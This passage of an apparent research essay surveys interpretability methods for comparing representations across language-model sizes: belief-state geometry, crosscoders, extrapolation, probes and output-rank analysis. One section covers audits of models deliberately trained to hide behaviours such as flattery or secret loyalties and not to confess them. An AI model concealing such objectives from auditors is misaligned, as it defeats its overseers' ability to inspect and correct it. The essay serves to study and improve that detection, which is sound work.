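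The belief-state account lies between the two views. Each hidden state has its own direction, as the linear hypothesis predicts, but one variable with three states needs a flat triangle rather than a line. If the variable is continuous, like the mean of a normal distribution, the states form a curve. Some emotions also seem to need more than one dimension. Goodfire's *Stories in space* reports that Llama 3.1 8B arranges six basic emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are, much as psychologists do.

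### What the theory predicts for a larger model

A belief state depends on the data, not the network. If two models of different sizes both predict the same data almost perfectly, they should represent the same belief states, and a linear map should recover the same shape from each. The larger model can differ only where the smaller one still predicts badly. This is a much stronger claim than the hypothesis that structure changes predictably with scale, because it specifies in advance the shape that models should approach as their predictions improve.

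The claim is hard to apply to language because no current model is close to perfect prediction, and none has enough coordinates to represent the full belief. Shai and colleagues infer that perfect prediction requires at least as many coordinates as the smallest equivalent machine has states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a text can combine in more than a million ways, far more than the 7,168 coordinates of Kimi K3. If the facts are independent, a model can track each one separately with only 20 numbers. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports that later experiments by Shai's group found that transformers do this when several independent machines jointly produce their training data.

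Facts about real texts are rarely independent. For example, a text in legal language is more likely to be formal and less likely to be a joke. A narrow model might have to ignore such connections, while a wider one could also track how each pair of facts is related, which adds 190 numbers for 20 facts. The theory implies that the extra connections would improve prediction, but it doesn't yet specify which ones a model of a given width will keep, so it can't predict how the space will change from one generation of models to the next.

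The word-count theory predicts that a larger model trained on the same text will have the same circle of months, since the word counts are the same. But Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn pairwise patterns before more complex ones. So what a model with trillions of parameters has learned beyond a smaller one is probably mostly complex patterns, which the theory doesn't cover.

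After learning to predict text, chatbots are trained further towards other goals. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small networks to predict a known hidden process and then to choose answers that depended on only part of the hidden state. After training on labelled answers, the networks' choices were only 15 per cent as sensitive as before to their belief about the rest of the state, although the part of that belief that affects the next symbol was still 98 per cent as decodable. When training included a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, the networks kept using that belief.

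In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared three Qwen models, with up to 4 billion parameters, before and after this further training. They gave both versions of each model sequences from hidden Markov models and could decode the beliefs about equally well from both, even though the training had reduced the effective dimension of the later layers by 12 to 19 per cent. A prediction based on pretraining data may therefore still describe a finished chatbot's state space, but it doesn't show which parts of that space affect the chatbot's output.

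### Why natural language resists a direct test

Researchers test the theory on Mess3 by comparing activations with beliefs they can calculate exactly. They can't do this for English. Any collection of text could in principle come from some hidden Markov model, but that model might need infinitely many states, and nobody knows what they are. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many machines can produce the same sequences. A researcher who chose the hidden states after looking at a model's activations could probably find some that fit.

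Jerpelea avoided the problem by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

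A linear probe identified the active direction from the new model's activations 57.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and an ideal observer who knew the process fully would be right 76.2 per cent of the time. The eight directions also formed a ring inside the new model. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true order fitted best. The true order fitted no better than average in a model whose training text jumped between the directions at random.

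The ring was not the most prominent pattern, however. It seemed to be at first, but the activations still carried traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour, and those traces alone could produce a circle. After Jerpelea excluded those cases, the ring accounted for 38 per cent of the differences between the eight average states and no longer appeared in the two main axes of variation. A researcher who didn't know the right order in advance could easily have missed it.

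Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, attempted the harder task of finding belief states in an ordinary model, Gemma-2-9B, where there is no known answer to check the results against. The search found 13 groups of features whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron. If a shape represents real belief states, position inside it should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three random groups did.

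Only one of the five also responded clearly to steering. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but the evidence is thin. Its steering score was 0.42, while one random group reached 0.36. It passed the prediction test only near the corners of its triangle, not in the middle, where the model's state should lie when several possibilities remain open. Levinson calls the results preliminary and says confirming them would require labelled tests that don't yet exist.

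Anyone with the training text can use word counts to predict the shape without labels, then check the prediction. This works for the circle of months and the curve of years because a fixed set of words names the points on each. There is no such set for a model's belief that its user is lying or that it is being tested, so researchers can't yet predict the shape of the beliefs that matter most for safety.

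## What would a sound study of a much larger model require?

When no theory predicts the state space of a larger model, researchers can extrapolate from measurements of smaller ones. They have to write the prediction down before anyone measures the larger model, because afterwards they could find a curve to fit almost any result.

### Predicting a measurement before making it

A team first measures one property in models of several sizes and fits a curve. The team records what the curve predicts for a larger model, with a margin of error, and states which results would count against the prediction. It then measures the larger model in the same way.

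The published figures on how similarly different models arrange common words can illustrate this. Murphy and Brostow found that CKA rose by 0.05 per tenfold increase in parameters, but also that it levelled off above about 1 billion. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters. If the average rise continued up to a model with 10 trillion, the score would increase by

0.05 × log₁₀(10,000 / 32) ≈ 0.12,

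which would take it from about 0.78 to 0.90. If the plateau continued, the score would stay at 0.78. One measurement could therefore separate the two predictions. The numbers are only illustrative, since the uncertainty in the slope alone allows a rise of anything from 0.05 to 0.22.

The measurement could also be misleading if the large model differed from the others in more than size. Gemma-3 models scored well below the average at every size, and if training lowered a 10-trillion-parameter model's score in a similar way, it could show no rise even if size did increase agreement. It would be better to predict the difference between the large model and a small one from the same developer. The team would also have to specify whether the prediction is based on total or active parameters. A 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts with the same active share as Kimi K3 would use about 370 billion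 parameters per token, and extrapolating from that gives a rise of only 0.05.

Researchers can first try the test on models they already have, by fitting the curve to the smaller ones and predicting the largest. In this case, a line fitted only to models below 1 billion parameters would have predicted too high a score at 32 billion. If a curve fails over that range, there is little reason to trust it for a model another 300 times larger.

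### Comparing two generations with one dictionary

An extrapolation test requires researchers to choose a property in advance, so it can miss changes that nobody thought to measure. To look for those, they can use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models from one list of features. Both models read the same text. Each has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the two encodings to get a single set of feature strengths. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's activation. Every feature thus has one direction in model A and another in model B, and the lengths of the two directions indicate which model the feature belongs to:

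R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

If the lengths are 0.9 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, R is 0.9 and the feature belongs mainly to the new model. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first study to apply crosscoders to models with different designs. Researchers had previously used them only to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that serves both models reduces the error for both. Even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89. They therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found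 more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, though usually with more false positives.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. One of the features reserved for Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and changing its strength changed how much Qwen censored its answers and how closely they followed the party's narratives. Strengthening a Llama feature made Llama assert American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. The crosscoders isolated all these features without anyone specifying the topics in advance.

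Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the supposedly exclusive features without the crosscoder, by fitting a linear map between Llama and Qwen. They used the map to transfer each feature to the other model, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similarly they behaved. These features failed to transfer more often than the most lopsided features of an ordinary crosscoder, as they should if they are really exclusive.

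The number of exclusive features is a poor measure of how much a state space has changed, because researchers choose in advance how many slots to reserve for them (5 per cent in the Llama and Qwen comparison). *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many features in the reserved slots correspond to shared concepts. Anthropic notes that a single comparison can turn up thousands of unique features, so researchers still have to work out which ones matter.

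A change in architecture can also look like a change in what a model represents. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a crosscoder found far more unique features in a dense model than in a mixture of experts. If a developer replaced a dense model with a larger mixture of experts, a crosscoder comparing the two would not separate the effects of size and architecture.

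A control can show how many "unique" features the method produces even when there is no real difference to find. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, trains a second, null crosscoder with the same amount of data, dictionary size and training procedure. It accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one. For two generations of language model, a suitable control would compare two copies of one model trained from different random starting points, though few teams could afford to train both copies unless the model were small.

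A developer that releases models every few months might prefer to keep one dictionary and attach each new model to it. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary on four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. It then froze the dictionary and attached Qwen3.5-2B, whose design was not represented among those four models, by training only a new encoder and decoder. The result explained 97 per cent as much variance as a dictionary built for that model alone, and the existing feature labels could be reused. Despite the small shortfall, the new model may have many concepts that the dictionary lacks, because a rare concept may account for very little variance. The method has not been tested on large models.

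### What can mislead

A direction can change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers using the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. The training examples included an "opposite day" prompt, in which the model is supposed to give wrong answers, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by tracking which answer the prompt called for. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The classifier still worked for basic science questions, but its classifications reversed on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. In a script where two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the classifications switched back and forth with the role the model was playing.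 Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The reversal was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and slight at 4 billion. A team that validated a factuality probe on the smallest model would have seen almost no sign of the problem. The evidence covers only a handful of conversations and three sizes in one family, but it suggests a serious risk in extrapolating from small models, because a tool may fail only in models that take a lot of compute to test. Researchers can look for such failures by repeating each test at several points in long conversations.

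The choice of text can also determine the result. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the state of Gemma 2 27B turns from one token to the next. With ordinary stories, the path became straighter in the middle layers, and shuffling the words weakened the effect. The path also became straighter as the model read a longer random walk over a grid of words and got better at predicting which words could come next, with a correlation of 0.87 between straightening and prediction. With lists of questions and answers, however, straightening was inconsistent and didn't track whether the model solved the task. A team comparing two generations of models on stories alone might conclude that better prediction means straighter paths, while a team using only questions might find no relation. A sound study should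 therefore test every size of model on the same mix of texts.

Missing random baselines are a particular danger in comparisons across sizes. Gröger and colleagues calculated that, when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, the upper limit on the resulting inflation grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Two six-layer models have 36 pairs, while Kimi K3 and the largest Llama 3 model have 11,718, which makes the limit about 1.6 times as high. The comparisons with shuffled items therefore have to include the same search for the best pair. If K shuffles produce m scores at least as high as the real one, the probability of getting such a score by chance is about

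(m + 1) / (K + 1).

With 999 shuffles and no equal or higher score, that is 0.001.

Without causal tests, readings of internal states can make two models look more alike than they are. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature's label matched the text that activated the feature, and these scores had correlations above 0.9 across their four models. The scores for whether the feature affected a model's output as the label implied had a correlation of only 0.37. Features that detected particular tokens never steered the output. If the researchers had examined only when features became active, they would have found nearly identical concepts in the four models and missed that the models use them differently. The factuality study by Lampinen and colleagues has a related gap. They read the states after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't check whether those states cause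 answers.

### Tests with a planted trait

Researchers rarely know what is hidden in a model, so they can't easily tell when a method has missed something. They therefore test the method by training a model to have a known trait and checking whether the method finds it. Anthropic ran a blind version of this test in which four teams investigated a model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them found its hidden objective.

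A larger benchmark suggests that methods for reading internal states don't yet beat good questioning. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. Varying the training produced 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model and had ten guesses at its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many different passages for the target to continue, and it didn't use activations.

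Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Average success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on these models but barely changed on those that had learned from example conversations. Part of the problem was that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes failed to use evidence from a tool. A stronger investigator might get more from the same tools. But any study that claims to show the value of internal states should include the success rate of an investigator that can only ask questions.

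How researchers plant a trait affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles' success rates still varied greatly between methods, and were usually among the lowest when the habit was mixed into the model's normal chat training. The researchers also trained new models on the written answers of models that already had a habit. Oracles identified the habit 16.3 per cent of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1 per cent in the models trained directly.

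*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found something similar in 33 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Training on one narrow subject left traces so strong that they were visible even on unrelated text, and the paper describes them as artificially stronger than those left by realistic training. Tests on planted traits are therefore likely to overstate how well a method would find traits that arose on their own.

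Szablewski and colleagues also generally got their best results by comparing the altered model with the original. A new frontier model has no nearly identical counterpart. Its predecessor differs from it in thousands of ways, so comparing the two would be much harder.

In a sound test for larger models, researchers would plant the same trait by several methods in models of several sizes, match how often the behaviour appears, and extrapolate the detection rate. Planting a trait doesn't require retraining every parameter. Sheshadri and colleagues left the original parameters alone and trained a small addition to each matrix, built from two narrow matrices of rank 64. For a square matrix as wide as Kimi K3, this would mean training about 918,000 numbers instead of 51 million. The trainer still has to run the full model on every example, which takes most of the compute when the model has trillions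 of parameters.

### Who can run these tests

The developer of a closed model can record its activations, save snapshots during training, plant traits before release, and train two models that differ only in size.

Outsiders can run most of the same tests on open models, except those that require the training data or earlier snapshots. Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each have at least a trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A version compressed to 4 bits would need about a quarter as many chips. Recording one layer for 100 million tokens, the amount Jiralerspong and Bricken used, would take another 1.4 terabytes. A well-funded university or a national institute could do this, but most individual researchers could not. Shared tools reduce the work. Fraser-Taliente and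 colleagues, for example, have released their training code and trained natural language autoencoders for popular open models.

The crosscoder comparisons so far have used models with up to 20 billion parameters, and the planted-trait tests have used models with up to 70 billion. Researchers could run much larger studies on open models without any company's permission.

Outside researchers who work with the companies don't always get access to a closed model's activations. Jiralerspong's crosscoder project, carried out through Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared only open models. The outside review that Anthropic commissioned of its J-space paper used an open Qwen model for its reproduction. The results that OpenAI published from the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra concern the model's behaviour and written reasoning.

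A developer could let outsiders check a prediction without giving them the model. Murphy and Brostow's comparison needs only the angle between each pair of word directions, which is about 1.06 million numbers for 1,456 words. These numbers include none of the model's parameters or activations, and outsiders couldn't infer the model's width from them as long as the width exceeded the number of words. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had computed the angles correctly, or ask an independent auditor to run the code.

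### What outputs alone reveal

Researchers can learn something about a model's internal states from its output scores, even without the developer's help. The unembedding computes the scores for the next token from only d numbers, where d is the model's width, so the scores always lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects more than d sets of scores can learn the width by counting the independent directions. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) reports that earlier researchers recovered the width and output matrix of commercial models. This only works if the company's interface reveals enough about the scores.

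Golowich and colleagues asked whether there is a similar structure over longer stretches of text. They took a set of opening passages, called histories, and a set of continuations, called futures. Their matrix has one row for each history h and one column for each combination of a future f and a possible next token z. The entry is

L(h; f, z) = log P(z | h, f) − average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′.

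The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. If one history's row were the average of two others, those three rows would have a rank of at most 2. If the whole matrix has low rank, a short list of numbers about each history is enough to calculate its scores after any continuation.

The researchers built matrices from up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They used five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how much each successive independent direction contributes to the matrix. The contribution of the ith direction fell roughly in proportion to i^−α, with α between 0.536 and 0.573. When α is above ½, the squared contributions add up to a finite total, so a fixed number of directions can capture a given share of the matrix no matter how large it grows. In an untrained model α was 0.374, so the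 faster decay comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

But the values are so close to ½ that the fixed number could be enormous. The researchers left the largest contribution out of their fit. If the other contributions exactly followed the law for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, capturing 90 per cent of the squared total would take more than ten trillion directions. "Nearly low-rank" therefore describes how the approximation behaves as the matrix grows; it doesn't mean that a handful of numbers can summarise a text.

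A rough approximation is still useful. Golowich and colleagues expressed one history as a weighted combination of others, then continued it for 15 tokens by combining the model's scores for the other histories. The total KL divergence, a standard measure of how much predictions differ, was 2.85 between these predictions and the model's real ones, compared with 6.46 for an earlier snapshot of the same model. It was 4.95 when the other histories were meaningless strings of shuffled tokens. However, the researchers had to query the model on the history they were trying to reconstruct to find the weights, and they only used short histories of at most 200 characters.

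So far, the result provides little evidence about the effect of growth, because only one of the models tested had more than 1.4 billion parameters. Its α was 0.536, while the four models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters had values from 0.561 to 0.573. If α kept falling with size and dropped below ½, a fixed number of directions would no longer be enough. The test would be easy to repeat on open models of many sizes, but for closed models it would require scores for at least the most likely tokens.

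Output scores also can't show how a model computes them. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model's matrix has rank at most d if and only if a much simpler machine could generate the same text with the same probabilities, using d internal numbers that it updates linearly after each token. A transformer with the same outputs might work differently inside. If it internally represents that a prompt may be a test, the matrix will reflect this only if researchers think to include a continuation whose score changes as a result.
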